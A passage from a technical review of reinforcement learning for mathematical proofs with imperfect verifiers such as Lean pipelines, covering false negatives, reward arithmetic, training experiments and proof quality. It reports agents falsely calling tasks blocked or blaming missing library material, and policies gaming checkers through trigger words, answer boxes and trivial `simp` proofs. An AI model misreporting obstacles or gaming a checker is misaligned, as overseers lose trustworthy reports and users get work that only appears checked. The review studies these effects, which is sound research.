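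At a ratio of 1:4, the two effects balance when about 24% of responses are wrong, and style A gains when fewer are. Once no wrong responses are left, proofs in style B receive less reward than average, and style A grows no matter how rare it is. So a short run could increase the policy's share of style B, and a longer run with the same reward could reverse the increase. This case extends the theorem by Sinha and colleagues, who did not apply it to verifier errors.

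Finally, the formula assumes a policy that can represent any distribution of responses. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested very simple policies that can't, because they choose each token based only on the previous one. Across eight random starting models, training made nearly all outputs valid, but variety collapsed every time, and the policies ended much further from the ideal distribution than the closest distribution they could represent. Large language models are far more flexible, but they also share parameters across problems and styles, so the ideal ratio is at best a rough guide to where they end up.

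### Eight correct proofs in one group

The push toward one style is easiest to see in a single GRPO group. Suppose all eight rollouts for a problem are correct, four in style A and four in style B. The pipeline accepts all four in style A but only one in style B. This example is also made up, but the arithmetic follows the GRPO formula.

Five rewards are 1 and three are 0, so the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.48. Each accepted proof gets an advantage of $0.375/0.484 \approx +0.77$, and each rejected one gets $-0.625/0.484 \approx -1.29$. The averages by style are

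$$\bar A_A = +0.77, \qquad \bar A_B = \frac{0.77 - 3\times 1.29}{4} \approx -0.77 .$$

The update makes style A more likely and style B less likely, although no response contained a mathematical mistake. As the policy gets better at a problem, groups like this become more common, and verifier errors account for a growing share of the differences in reward, including all the differences in groups without wrong responses.

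One such group is weak evidence about the pipeline. If acceptance did not depend on style, five acceptances among these eight proofs would still be split this way between the styles about one time in 14. Other groups would show the reverse pattern, and the effects on the policy would cancel on average. If the pipeline consistently accepts one style more often, the effects accumulate. With acceptance rates of 0.9 and 0.6 and equal numbers of each style, the average advantages in a large group would be about +0.35 and −0.35, smaller than in the example but in the same direction at every step.

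### Neglect and push

Uneven rejection does not always produce such a push. If Mathlib lacks the definitions for a whole topic, the pipeline rejects every rollout on it, so all advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the topic. Egashira and colleagues point out that performance in a domain the verifier always rejects can at best stay the same. The pipeline neglects the topic but does not reward one way of handling it over another.

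The policy can still change on neglected problems. Training on other topics changes the same parameters, so habits rewarded in algebra might spread to combinatorics problems that never earn a reward. This is plausible, but it isn't a result of any of these models, which treat each problem separately. A fallback reward such as JURY-RL's can also push the policy toward less popular answers on neglected problems.

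Topics with very low recall are nearly neglected. If the pipeline accepts 5% of correct proofs regardless of style, it rejects every proof in a group of eight correct ones about 66% of the time. In most of the remaining groups it accepts exactly one, which gets an advantage of about +2.6, while the other seven get about −0.4 despite being equally correct. These differences average out over many groups, but the policy learns slowly and from very noisy updates.

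When Lean checks only the final answer, as in design (a), any two styles that reach the right answer have $a = b$, so the factor $e^{(a-b)/\beta}$ is 1. Within a problem, one style then earns more reward than another only if it reaches the right answer more often, as it should.

When the pipeline translates the proof itself, as in design (b), $a$ and $b$ can differ, and this difference pushes the policy directly. Design (c) has a similar effect on the choice of steps.

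Neglect of a topic and pressure toward one style of proof call for different remedies. A new library definition can end the neglect by raising average recall on the topic above zero. But if it makes one style of proof formalizable before the others, it can also start pushing the policy's proofs there toward that style.

### When the push does little harm

A policy usually commits to a proof style before it is clear whether the proof will work. Its expected reward then depends on how often each style produces sound proofs, as well as on how often the pipeline accepts them. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the shares of attempts in each style that are sound. If the pipeline accepts no unsound proofs, the expected rewards are $a s_A$ and $b s_B$. (This calculation, too, is an extension and does not appear in the papers above.)

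When the acceptance rates are equal, the reward favors whichever style is sound more often, as the designers intend. When the rates are 0.9 for style A and 0.6 for style B, the reward favors style A whenever $s_A$ is more than two thirds of $s_B$. Suppose 90% of attempts in style B are sound. If more than 90% of attempts in style A are sound, the reward moves the policy toward the more reliable style, but more strongly than necessary. If the share for style A is between 60% and 90%, the reward moves the policy toward the less reliable style. Below 60%, style B receives more reward despite its lower acceptance rate.

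The push toward the style that is easier to formalize is good when that style is also sound more often, and close to harmless when both styles are equally sound and users only need a valid proof. The first condition is plausible, since writing out each case and constant leaves less room for hidden errors, but whether it holds for real proofs is an empirical question. Even if it does, the policy could lose a style that explains more or that works on problems where the other fails.

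The loss need not be permanent. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that with a KL penalty, the optimal policy keeps some probability on every response that the original model could give. At a ratio of 5:1, style B would still appear in about one correct proof in six. But the 1,800-fold factor in the table turns a ratio of 1:4 into about 450:1, and a group of eight would then contain a proof in style B less than 2% of the time.

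## Training experiments with imperfect verifiers

The theory predicts that random rejections mostly slow a policy's learning, while rejections that fall unevenly can change how it writes. Published training runs support the first prediction reasonably well. The clearest support for the second comes from a checker that rejected English, not from Lean, because the runs that used Lean either had it check only final answers or trained on logic puzzles.

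### Lean rewards for final answers

Chen and colleagues trained three small models with JURY-RL, which rewards the majority answer if Lean proves it. Each model worked through 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset six times. For comparison, they also trained the same models with a reward based on stored correct answers. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks, five in mathematics and four in programming, instruction following and general knowledge.

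| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (before training) | 23.95 | 28.01 | 29.48 |
| Stored right answers | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |
| Lean, with ResZero if it proves nothing | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| Lean, with zero reward if it proves nothing | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| Lean, with reward for the majority answer if it proves nothing | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |

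ResZero is the fallback described earlier, which slightly penalizes the majority answer and redistributes reward among the others. With it, every model trained on the Lean reward scored within about a third of a point of the same model trained on stored answers. The comparison is noisier on mathematics alone. Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.5 points higher with stored answers than with the Lean reward when scores were averaged over many samples per problem, but 1.5 points lower in a single-sample evaluation.

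Giving no reward when Lean proved nothing lowered scores by 0.7 to 1.9 points compared with ResZero. Rewarding the majority answer in those cases lowered the two Qwen models' scores by 7 to 10 points, and they no longer solved any AIME problems.

False negatives probably account for only a small part of the harm from the zero reward. In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, Lean proved the majority answer for 53.0% of groups at the start and 70.7% at checkpoint 400, while the majority answer was correct in 50.9% and 67.9%. If the pipeline's precision stayed at the published 84.5%, Lean failed to confirm a correct majority answer in about 6% of all groups at the start and 8% at checkpoint 400, or 13% and 28% of the unconfirmed groups. In the other unconfirmed groups, the majority answer was wrong, and the zero reward did nothing to move the policy away from it.

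When the majority is right, ResZero rewards a wrong answer, as in the earlier example with rollouts split four, three and one. With the penalty weight used in the experiments, the three answers get advantages of about −0.02, +0.84 and −2.42, so a false negative barely discourages the right answer but strongly encourages the second most common one. The averages in the table suggest that this happened too rarely to do much harm.

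The most informative test varied the number of proof attempts. Recall was about three times as high with 16 attempts as with one, and precision hardly changed, but the policies reached similar final accuracy. JURY-RL stores its verdicts and reuses them when the same problem and answer come up again, so a chance failure to prove a right answer could count against it for the rest of the run. The similar final accuracy fits the theory of uniform errors, but ResZero supplied a signal whenever proof search failed, and a pipeline without it might lose more accuracy.

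A Qwen model that improves under a poor reward may do so for reasons other than the reward's accuracy. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse.

#### Diversity of answers

JURY-RL did better than stored answers on pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts. It scored 59.4% against 55.4% on the smallest model, 48.5% against 45.5% on Llama and 64.0% against 62.5% on the largest. About four fifths of the smallest model's gain comes from five additional AIME problems, so that gain could easily be luck. With zero reward in place of ResZero, the smallest model fell to 48.0%, slightly below its score before training.

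Chen and colleagues also tracked the average number of different answers per problem, which stayed high with JURY-RL and collapsed when the reward was a plain majority vote. This number measures how widely the policy explores, since every additional answer to a problem with one right answer is wrong. It does not measure variety in proof method, because eight proofs by the same method could still give eight different answers. Lean receives only the final answer, so these runs cannot show whether a Lean reward shifts a policy's proof style.

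### When the policy has to write the Lean itself

Chen, Zhou and Zhang included Lean proofs in the reward in the experiments that led to PRoSFI, the structured-step method described earlier under design (c). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 769 synthetic logic problems, in which the model has to decide whether a statement about invented people is true or false. They rewarded one version of the model only for the right answer, required a second to follow its reasoning with complete Lean proofs, and had a third write the structured steps. They used GPT-OSS-120B, an open language model, to judge whether the reasoning behind each right answer was sound.

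| Reward | Right answer, hard set | Right answer, extra set | Right and sound, hard set | Right and sound, extra set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer only | 91.3% | 87.0% | 22.0% | 11.9% |
| Answer and full Lean proofs | 92.3% | 83.2% | 33.1% | 10.5% |
| Answer and structured steps | 93.0% | 91.9% | 76.1% | 56.1% |

The model that wrote full Lean proofs received the top reward on only 13.77% of the hard set and 4.35% of the extra set, which contains newly generated, more difficult problems. Compared with the answer-only reward, accuracy and soundness both fell on the extra set, but on the hard set accuracy rose by 1 point and soundness by 11 points. The paper's text says that both measures fell, but its results show this only for the extra set.

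These figures also give a lower bound on the false-negative rate. On the hard set, 33.1% of responses were correct and sound, but at most 13.8% of all responses were both sound and fully rewarded. At least 58% of the sound responses therefore received less than the full reward (0.3 at most). The same calculation gives 58% for the extra set. Both bounds depend on the language model's judgements of which responses were sound, so errors in those judgements would change them.

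When a Lean proof did compile, it was typically a single call to `simp`, a general simplification command, and had little to do with the reasoning in the prose. This looks like a policy that has learned the easiest way to pass the checker, although the same kind of model already relied on such commands before any training. Without counts from before and after training, one can't tell how much the reward increased their use.

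#### Why structured steps did better

Suppose the premises are that (1) everyone who trains daily is fit, (2) everyone who is fit may enter the race, and (3) Ana trains daily. In the structured format, the model writes "Ana is fit" as step 4 and lists premises 1 and 3 as its dependencies. It then writes "Ana may enter" as step 5, which depends on premise 2 and step 4. The checker turns each step into a separate problem, such as whether "Ana is fit" follows from premises 1 and 3, and an automatic tool searches for a proof. The model has to state each conclusion formally, but it doesn't have to write a formal proof.

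This removes the rejections caused by bad Lean code, and the top reward then matched the judge's assessment of soundness much more closely than answer correctness did. The method also worked on puzzles in which each islander either always lies or always tells the truth. With eight islanders, one more than in training, soundness rose from 47.9% to 80.9% and accuracy from 94.3% to 97.4%.

Logic puzzles leave out most of what makes mathematics hard to formalize. The prompt already states the premises in formal language, so no formalizer has to infer a type or a missing assumption. Each step follows from fewer than five earlier statements and needs no lemma from Mathlib. A step in a mathematical proof, such as "by compactness, some subsequence converges", can also depend on only one or two earlier lines, but a tool needs the right definition of compactness and a theorem about it to check the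 step. The experiment is good evidence that a policy learns more when it doesn't have to write Lean proofs, but it provides little evidence of how many correct mathematical steps such a checker would reject.

#### A side effect of compulsory checks

In January 2026, Cao and colleagues published a related system in which the model alternates between prose and formal checks run by a program. Their reinforcement learning reward depends on the final answer and the format of the response, and a failed check does not lower it directly. The runs therefore don't measure the effect of wrong rejections, but an early version of the system showed that requiring formal checks can change how a model reasons.

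In that version, the supervised training examples included an explicit verdict such as "proved" after every block of reasoning. Models trained on them stopped doing some arithmetic directly. For example, a model would assert that $A+B=C$ and use a logic solver to confirm it. Mathematics scores fell, then recovered substantially once the team let the model calculate without a verdict and kept formal checks for logical steps. The models used the form that produced a verdict even where it made them worse at the task, but they learned this from examples rather than from a reward, so the result is only an analogy for a Lean pipeline.

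### Right answers in the wrong format

Most reinforcement learning in mathematics uses simpler checkers than Lean, which extract the final answer and compare it with a stored one using fixed rules. These checkers also reject correct work, and researchers have studied the consequences in more detail than they have for Lean.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes a way to find such errors by rewriting the stored answer in a form that is certain to have the same meaning. Any rejection is then a false negative, and nobody needs to adjudicate it. Gupta and Joshi summarize an audit of this kind, in which four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites. For one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures within its intended range. On ordinary model outputs in mathematics, average recall is between 86% and 93%, with precision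 of at least 99%. In general science, recall falls to between 35% and 58%.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reexamined 226,000 responses that a widely used checker had rejected. In 38.5% of these cases, two language models both labeled the response correct, and a manual check of 200 such cases found one mistake. The team had sampled about a million responses in all, so if nearly all the accepted responses were correct, the checker's false-negative rate, meaning the share of correct responses it rejected, was about 10%. The most common causes of wrongful rejections were words in the answer, differences in formatting, and differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

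The effect on training was larger because the team chose difficult problems. On average, up to 20% of the rollouts at a training step were false negatives. Early in training, the checker marked every rollout wrong for 50% of the problems, while the language models did so for 35%. The difference, 15% of the problems, should have given the policy a training signal but gave none. This gap narrowed later, presumably because more groups contained at least one answer in a form that the checker accepted.

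To correct these errors, Xu and colleagues trained a small language model, TinyV, to recheck every rejected answer. This added about 6% to the cost of training. The table shows the final accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B after training on 5,000 problems known to cause false negatives, with and without TinyV. The last row is for a model trained with the plain checker on 5,000 other problems with easy-to-check answers.

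| Training | Hard-to-check answers | MATH | AMC | Olympiad |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| With TinyV | 68.7% | 73.4% | 43.4% | 32.4% |
| Plain checker | 58.6% | 72.4% | 44.6% | 31.7% |
| Plain checker, easy-to-check problems | 53.0% | 72.6% | 38.6% | 32.5% |

Nearly all of the gain is in the first column, a benchmark of 250 problems whose answers rule-based checkers tend to misjudge. The team graded it with language models, so the plain checker's rejection of certain formats did not lower the scores there. False negatives evidently did the most harm on the kinds of problem that produced them, while scores on the usual benchmarks barely changed. A second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 6.4 points on the hard-to-check problems and had smaller gains or mixed results elsewhere.

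The last row is relevant to Lean pipelines, which commonly drop problems that don't formalize well. The model trained on easy-to-check problems scored about the same as the others on MATH but 15.7 points lower than the TinyV model on the hard-to-check benchmark. Some of this difference may have other causes. The two training sets came from different collections, and half of the hard-to-check benchmark came from the same collection as the problems in the first two rows.

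### Random noise in groups and in single rollouts

Researchers can separate the amount of error from its pattern by starting with a nearly perfect verifier and adding mistakes on purpose. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye did this in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), using short Python exercises with three tests each. They flipped test results at random during training and evaluated the final model with the unaltered tests.

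The main model, Qwen3 8B, tolerated a good deal of noise when every result in a group of eight rollouts was flipped together. Its average score late in training was within one point of the 89.0% it reached without noise at the tested noise rates up to 20%, and two points lower at 30%. At 40% the loss was substantial. With three to six runs per setting, the uncertainty is larger than the differences at noise rates up to 30%. At 20% noise, the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

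A short calculation explains the tolerance. Flipping all rewards in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A,$$

which still points in the right direction as long as $p$ is below one half.

At the same noise rate, flipping individual rollouts lowered scores more than flipping whole groups. With 10% noise, Qwen3 8B's best score was 89.1% with group flips and 86.4% with individual flips, compared with 90.0% without noise. For GLM4 9B, the corresponding scores were 90.0%, 86.6% and 90.5%. Most of the individual-flip settings had only one or two runs, but the order was the same for both models.

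In design (a) with a zero-reward fallback, a failed Lean proof search only removes the group from the update and never reverses the ranking of its rollouts. In design (b), each proof passes or fails separately, so a correct proof can rank below another correct proof or tie with a wrong one. By analogy with the Python results, the same false-negative rate should harm training more in design (b).

The analogy is loose because the flips also turned failures into passes. False positives seem to do more harm than false negatives. Gupta and Joshi report that in the code-generation experiments by Rad and colleagues, with Youden's index fixed at 0.3, final accuracy was 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives. The model trained with a clean verifier reached 20.8%.

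Replacing Lean with a more lenient judge could hurt training more than the higher recall helps. Plesner and colleagues tried two language models as judges, and both accepted more than 90% of the correct test outcomes. The policy trained with the smaller judge, which had lower precision, peaked at 70.4%, while the one trained with the larger judge reached 87.1%.

Plesner and colleagues resampled the noise each time a problem came up, so a response that failed in one epoch could pass in the next, as can happen when a proof search fails by bad luck. Their experiments don't model a verifier that fails on the same kind of response every time.

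### When the checker always rejects one kind of correct response

Egashira and colleagues tested persistent errors of this sort. They trained policies on generated arithmetic tasks, whose answers a program can determine exactly, and built particular mistakes into the checker. Random false negatives mostly just slowed learning, although an OLMo model ended at a lower accuracy when the checker rejected half of its correct responses.

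The results differed when the rejections depended on a property of the response. Gupta and Joshi report that a policy whose checker rejected answers in English learned to answer in Chinese. When the rejections covered a whole domain of tasks, the policy could not avoid them by changing its responses, and its performance plateaued.

These two outcomes match the push and the neglect that the theory predicts. Gupta and Joshi mention a smaller example of the push outside controlled experiments, in which policies learned to append an answer box because a popular checker looked for one.

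The language experiment is the best available evidence that systematic false negatives can change how a policy presents correct work, but it is an extreme case. Its checker separated the two languages completely, whereas a Lean pipeline might accept 90% of the proofs in one style and 60% in another. The policy could also switch languages without changing the mathematics, but a policy that gives up classical geometry for coordinates has to find a different proof, which it may not manage on some problems. Both differences suggest that proof style would shift more slowly and less completely in a Lean pipeline.

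In one of Egashira and colleagues' experiments with false positives, the checker accepted any response that contained the word "python", right or wrong, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When another trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. The damage depended on how often the policy already produced the trigger and how much more reward it earned by doing so. If the same is true of proof styles, a policy that already writes one in every five proofs with coordinates has many more chances to learn that Lean accepts such proofs more often, while a policy that almost never writes them might not discover this during a short run.

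### Hard problems may lose the most

An average false-negative rate can also hide large differences between easy and hard problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier that judges responses without a stored answer rejected 49.0% of the correct responses to the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. The share of wrong responses it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them got stronger.

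That verifier was not Lean, and the study did not use it to train a policy. A Lean pipeline could easily show the same pattern, because harder problems tend to need longer proofs and less common lemmas. JURY-RL's formalizer, for instance, failed far more often on the AIME problems than on easier ones.

Losing correct responses would also hurt training more on hard problems. Suppose the policy solves a hard problem in one of eight attempts. A group of eight rollouts contains at least one correct response about 66% of the time. If the pipeline rejects 49% of correct responses at random, the group contains an accepted one only 41% of the time, so more than a third of the useful groups are lost. On an easy problem that the policy nearly always solves, losing 0.6% of correct responses hardly matters. A larger share of updates would therefore go to problems the policy can already solve, even if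 the average false-negative rate looked acceptable.

### No measurement of proof style

None of these runs measured the mix of proof styles before and after training on a Lean reward for informal proofs. JURY-RL counted different final answers, and that count could stay the same even if a policy switched every proof from classical geometry to coordinates. PRoSFI had more suitable data, because each response names the rule behind every step, but its results concern accuracy and soundness. A change in the mix of logical rules would also be a poor measure of a shift in proof style, such as from algebraic proofs to counting arguments.

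## Observed proofs and expert judgement: easy to formalize, sound or insightful

The training runs did not record which kinds of proof their policies came to prefer, so the next best evidence is the proofs that trained systems write. Most of this evidence comes from provers, which write Lean themselves and are rewarded when Lean accepts it. Their proofs are often long and repetitive, and rely heavily on automation. It is much less clear that a policy writing informal proofs would come to write proofs with the same traits.

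### Proofs from provers trained on Lean's verdict

In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to shorten the proofs that such provers produce. They describe these proofs as correct but convoluted, with redundant steps and strong automation where a simple step would do. Seed-Prover's Lean proof of the first problem of the 2025 IMO has 4,357 lines and 16 times as many characters as its informal counterpart. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which depends only on correctness and so does not increase when a prover leaves out a useless step.

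Their system first deletes commands that have no effect, which removed about 10% of the text on miniF2F and 7% on PutnamBench. The model then proposes shorter versions, Lean discards the ones that fail, and the process repeats from the shortest one left. The table gives lengths in Lean tokens. The miniF2F and PutnamBench proofs come from another prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, and the IMO proofs come from Seed-Prover.

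| Proofs | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| miniF2F, average of 194 | 334 | 75 | 87.9% |
| PutnamBench, average of 75 | 1,468 | 811 | 57.2% |
| IMO 2025, problem 1 | 36,478 | 20,506 | 43.8% |
| IMO 2025, problem 3 | 16,377 | 7,907 | 51.7% |
| IMO 2025, problem 4 | 29,147 | 14,531 | 50.1% |
| IMO 2025, problem 5 | 8,658 | 4,002 | 53.8% |

(The first two reductions are averages of each proof's own percentage, so they are larger than the average lengths imply.)

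Shorter proofs are not always better. Of the 75 PutnamBench proofs, 50 ran more than 10% faster after shortening, but a few in the two benchmarks became much slower because the model had replaced an efficient method with brute force. For example, it used `interval_cases`, a command that splits a claim about a whole number in a limited range into one case per value. To prove that $n^2+n$ is even for every $n$ from 1 to 20, the command would produce twenty cases, while a person would notice that either $n$ or $n+1$ is even. When Gu and colleagues minimized Lean's computing effort instead of length, the slow proofs disappeared and the resulting proofs were slightly longer.

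There are few other documented cases of a trained system passing over a conceptual proof. The brute force came from a model rewarded for brevity, and MechGeo's designers chose to use coordinates in its geometry proofs. PRoSFI's one-command proofs are a closer example, but the same kind of model already wrote them before training. Gu and colleagues didn't compare the provers with their earlier versions either, so it is unclear how much of the bloat reinforcement learning added.

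Gu and colleagues compared their own model before and after reinforcement learning. On PutnamBench, the average reduction from a single attempt rose from 6.9% to 14.9%, but the reduction from the best of 32 attempts fell from 24.7% to 21.1%. (On miniF2F, the best-of-32 figure hardly changed.) They attribute the fall to a loss of diversity. Lean checked the model's output directly, with no formalizer in between that could reject correct work, so a policy can evidently lose diversity without any false negatives, as the theory predicts.

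### A verified proof under expert review

A formal proof can have worse faults than length. Ilin and Nugent (2026), in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, had the agent Claude Code formalize Grothendieck's vanishing theorem (certain algebraic invariants of a space are zero above its dimension). They wrote the Lean statement by hand and gave the agent a textbook proof to follow. After nine days of work, the agent had about 5,000 lines of Lean with no gaps. One of the two researchers, a Lean expert, then reviewed the code for a week. Agents spent two weeks responding to the criticisms, and the expert reviewed the result.

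The argument was in good order and followed the textbook. The definitions were the weakest part. The agent introduced 62, and the expert considered only one of them properly done. One of the others only renamed the statement that $n$ is less than the dimension of $X$. This is harmful because `simp` works from the form of an expression, so the new name can stop it from simplifying a goal.

The intermediate results had a related fault. In several places the natural lemma was $x=y$, but the agent proved only that $x=0$ implies $y=0$, because that was all the rest of the proof needed. Ilin and Nugent call this the path of least resistance. The agents made every specific generalization the expert asked for but found almost none on their own, and the definitions did not noticeably improve.

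The project also gives a reason to distrust models' explanations of their own failures. During long runs, the agents tended to call a task "blocked" or blame a "genuine mathlib gap". The prompts eventually forbade both phrases, and the agents finished the proof. Mathlib did lack some of the necessary theory, but the agents could write it. A pipeline that asks a model whether a rejection was Lean's fault may therefore get too many answers that blame missing library material.

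This is one project, and the reviewer is also an author. Ilin and Nugent don't describe how Claude was trained, so nobody can trace the poor definitions to a Lean reward, although the agent was working toward the target such a reward sets. The problem extends beyond their project. According to *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026), fully automated formalizations can still be hard to read, and Mathlib often turns away low-quality contributions written by AI.

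### Why Lean code is indirect evidence

Lean code can be ugly even when the mathematics behind it is elegant. Ilin and Nugent's agent followed a conceptual textbook proof, but the expert still found long stretches of intermediate statements and a file of almost 800 lines for basic facts about cohomology. Judging the argument by this code would have been unfair. A short formal proof is no better a guide to the quality of the informal argument, because the same call to `simp` can accompany careful or careless prose.

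The incentives also differ, because a prover is not penalized for extra lines that compile, whereas in design (b) every extra step in an informal proof is another step that the formalizer can get wrong. The bloat that Gu and colleagues found might therefore not carry over to informal proofs. A preference for steps that the automation handles well is more likely to carry over, because such steps help in both settings.

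### Training a model to satisfy a weaker checker

The nearest experiment on informal solutions did not use Lean. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems. Their "prover" writes ordinary prose. They first rewarded a model only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each question in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible even though the answers were still correct. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. They made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimized ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

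The team then added a much smaller model as a verifier, with about a thousandth of the large model's pretraining compute. Training alternated between the two:

- The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using samples from all earlier rounds.
- The large model learned to convince the verifier. In a "helpful" role it had to do so with correct solutions, and in a "sneaky" role with incorrect ones.

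At the end of training, people could judge the helpful solutions just as well as solutions from before training. The model kept about half the accuracy gain that came from rewarding answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call the missing half a legibility tax.

Their reward deliberately penalized some correct work. In the helpful role, a correct solution received −1 if the verifier rated it no more convincing than the average for that problem. A variant that always ranked correct solutions above wrong ones worked less well, because the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. A false negative in a Lean pipeline affects the policy in a similar way, since correct work loses reward for being hard to check. In this experiment, the effect on the writing helped human readers.

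That outcome depended on the verifier's size. With a verifier ten times smaller still, training became unstable and produced weak models whose solutions were hard to read. With a verifier as large as the model it checked, accuracy was high but legibility was poor. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems. The verifiers that worked had learned from human mathematical writing, so solutions that were easy for them to check were probably also easy for people to follow. Lean checks fail for different reasons, such as an undeclared type or a lemma that Mathlib lacks. A Lean reward could help readers by making informal proofs more explicit, but it could instead favor whatever `simp` can finish, which would not help them.

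The experiment used one easy dataset with known answers, and it trained the model for legibility on the same text where it worked out the solution. Kirchner and colleagues suggested separating solving a problem from making the solution legible. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) does this by training a solver only for correctness, then training a separate translator to turn its solutions into a checkable form. A formalizer has much the same job as the translator. Training the formalizer while keeping the solver fixed prevents the checker from influencing how the solver reasons, but that influence returns if Lean's verdict on the translation becomes the solver's reward.

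### Formalizable, sound and insightful

Whether a shift in style would be a loss depends on what one values in a proof, and three different qualities are easy to run together:

- A proof is formalizable, for a given pipeline, if the formalizer and prover can turn it into Lean code that compiles within the time limit.
- It is sound if every step follows from what came before.
- It is insightful if a reader learns why the theorem is true or gains an idea that works elsewhere.

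The chessboard problem from earlier shows how these properties differ, even on a smaller board. Remove two opposite corners from a four-by-four board, and 14 squares remain. There are 20 places to put a domino, so there are 77,520 ways to choose seven of them, and a program can check them all and find that none covers the board. This proof is sound, and it can be formalized because it needs only a finite calculation, but it doesn't explain why the dominoes can't cover the board. The coloring argument explains why in two sentences and works just as well on the full board, where a program would have to check about $10^{27}$ choices, but it takes more work to formalize.

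An attempt can also be insightful without proving its target. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying at about age 11 to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes. He failed, but by taking differences of successive cubes, then differences of those differences, he found that for $n$th powers in general the process ends in a constant sequence equal to $n!$. A reward for correct proofs would rightly give that attempt nothing, even though he says he learned a lot from it.

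Measurements on current models suggest that correctness does not guarantee quality. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2026) compared informal solutions to 382 competition problems, counting only pairs in which both solutions were correct and complete. A language model judged which solution relied less on calculation and which was easier to follow. To measure conciseness, a model shortened each solution as far as it could without changing the argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions were on average 3.5 times as long as they needed to be. Most of the quality measures correlated only weakly with accuracy.

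Petrov and colleagues also measured variety of method, which the training runs left out. They sampled four solutions per problem from each model, had a language model group the correct ones by technique, and computed the entropy of the groups:

$$H = -\sum_{j} P_j \log P_j ,$$

where $P_j$ is the share of a model's correct solutions that use technique $j$. Four solutions by one method give 0, and four by four different methods give $\log 4$, the maximum. Their results compare finished models with undisclosed training histories, so they don't show what any particular reward did to variety.

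### Is a preference for formalizable proofs a preference for rigour?

One reply to these worries is that a proof Lean can't confirm is probably flawed, so a policy that learns to write formalizable proofs is learning rigour. The audit of LeanPRM supports this reply. The judge found errors far more often in the rejected proofs than in the accepted ones, so across all proofs the reward strongly favors sound ones.

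The reply is weaker when both proofs are sound, which is the case that matters for style. If Mathlib gains a lemma that lets a previously failing proof compile, the proof's reward goes from 0 to 1, even though the informal proof is unchanged and exactly as rigorous as before. Similarly, LeanSide wrongly rejected students who took unusual routes, and a larger set of prepared lemmas would have prevented some of those rejections. Pegden's view that any rigorous proof can be elaborated to any level of detail doesn't support the reply either. It implies that a pipeline with unlimited time would treat all rigorous proofs alike, but a real pipeline favors the ones that take the least work to formalize.

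Formalizing a single proof in Lean sometimes requires both more rigour and mere conversion work. In the angle chase with two circles, the informal proof should have stated the arrangement of points, as Lean requires, but a geometer would lose nothing without the lemmas for converting between kinds of angle.

Petrov and colleagues offer a more modest version of the reply. They describe proofs that rely heavily on calculation as harder to read but often more rigorous, and less likely to omit a small but important step. They don't test this claim, but they give it as a reason not to assume that less calculation is always better. If they are right, a push toward calculation would make proofs somewhat more reliable but harder to read, a trade-off some users would want.

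Kevin Buzzard uses Lean to check informal mathematics in a way that avoids most of this problem. He asked for a formal version of the model-written counterexample to Grothendieck's question because he wanted to know whether the result was true before spending time reading it. If the formalization had failed, he would have lost little. *ai for mathematicians* (2025) quotes him as wanting systems to explain what makes a proof work as well as to prove the theorem correctly.

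### A verifier that reads ordinary proofs

Another response is to drop Lean from the reward and train a model to grade informal proofs directly, as Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did at scale in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They argue mainly against rewarding final answers, which can be right by luck and don't exist for many theorems. They regard proof assistants as reliable and expect progress on informal proofs to help formal ones. Still, their method avoids the bottlenecks of formalization, because a model that grades prose doesn't need Mathlib definitions or a translation into Lean.

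Experts graded model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omitted details) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The verifier learned to predict these grades and to list the faults it found. It could get full reward by predicting the right grade while inventing the faults, so the team trained a second model to check that the faults were real. This raised the average quality of the verifier's reports, as scored by the second model, from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the grades less accurate. The team then used GRPO to train the policy on the verifier's grades, plus a smaller reward for assessing its own proof honestly.

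Using a large amount of compute per problem, the resulting model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Experts checked these proofs. The team also tested single attempts on 91 problems of its own, more than half of them in geometry and combinatorics, the areas where Lean pipelines have had the most trouble. The model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category, though the team's own verifier graded these attempts.

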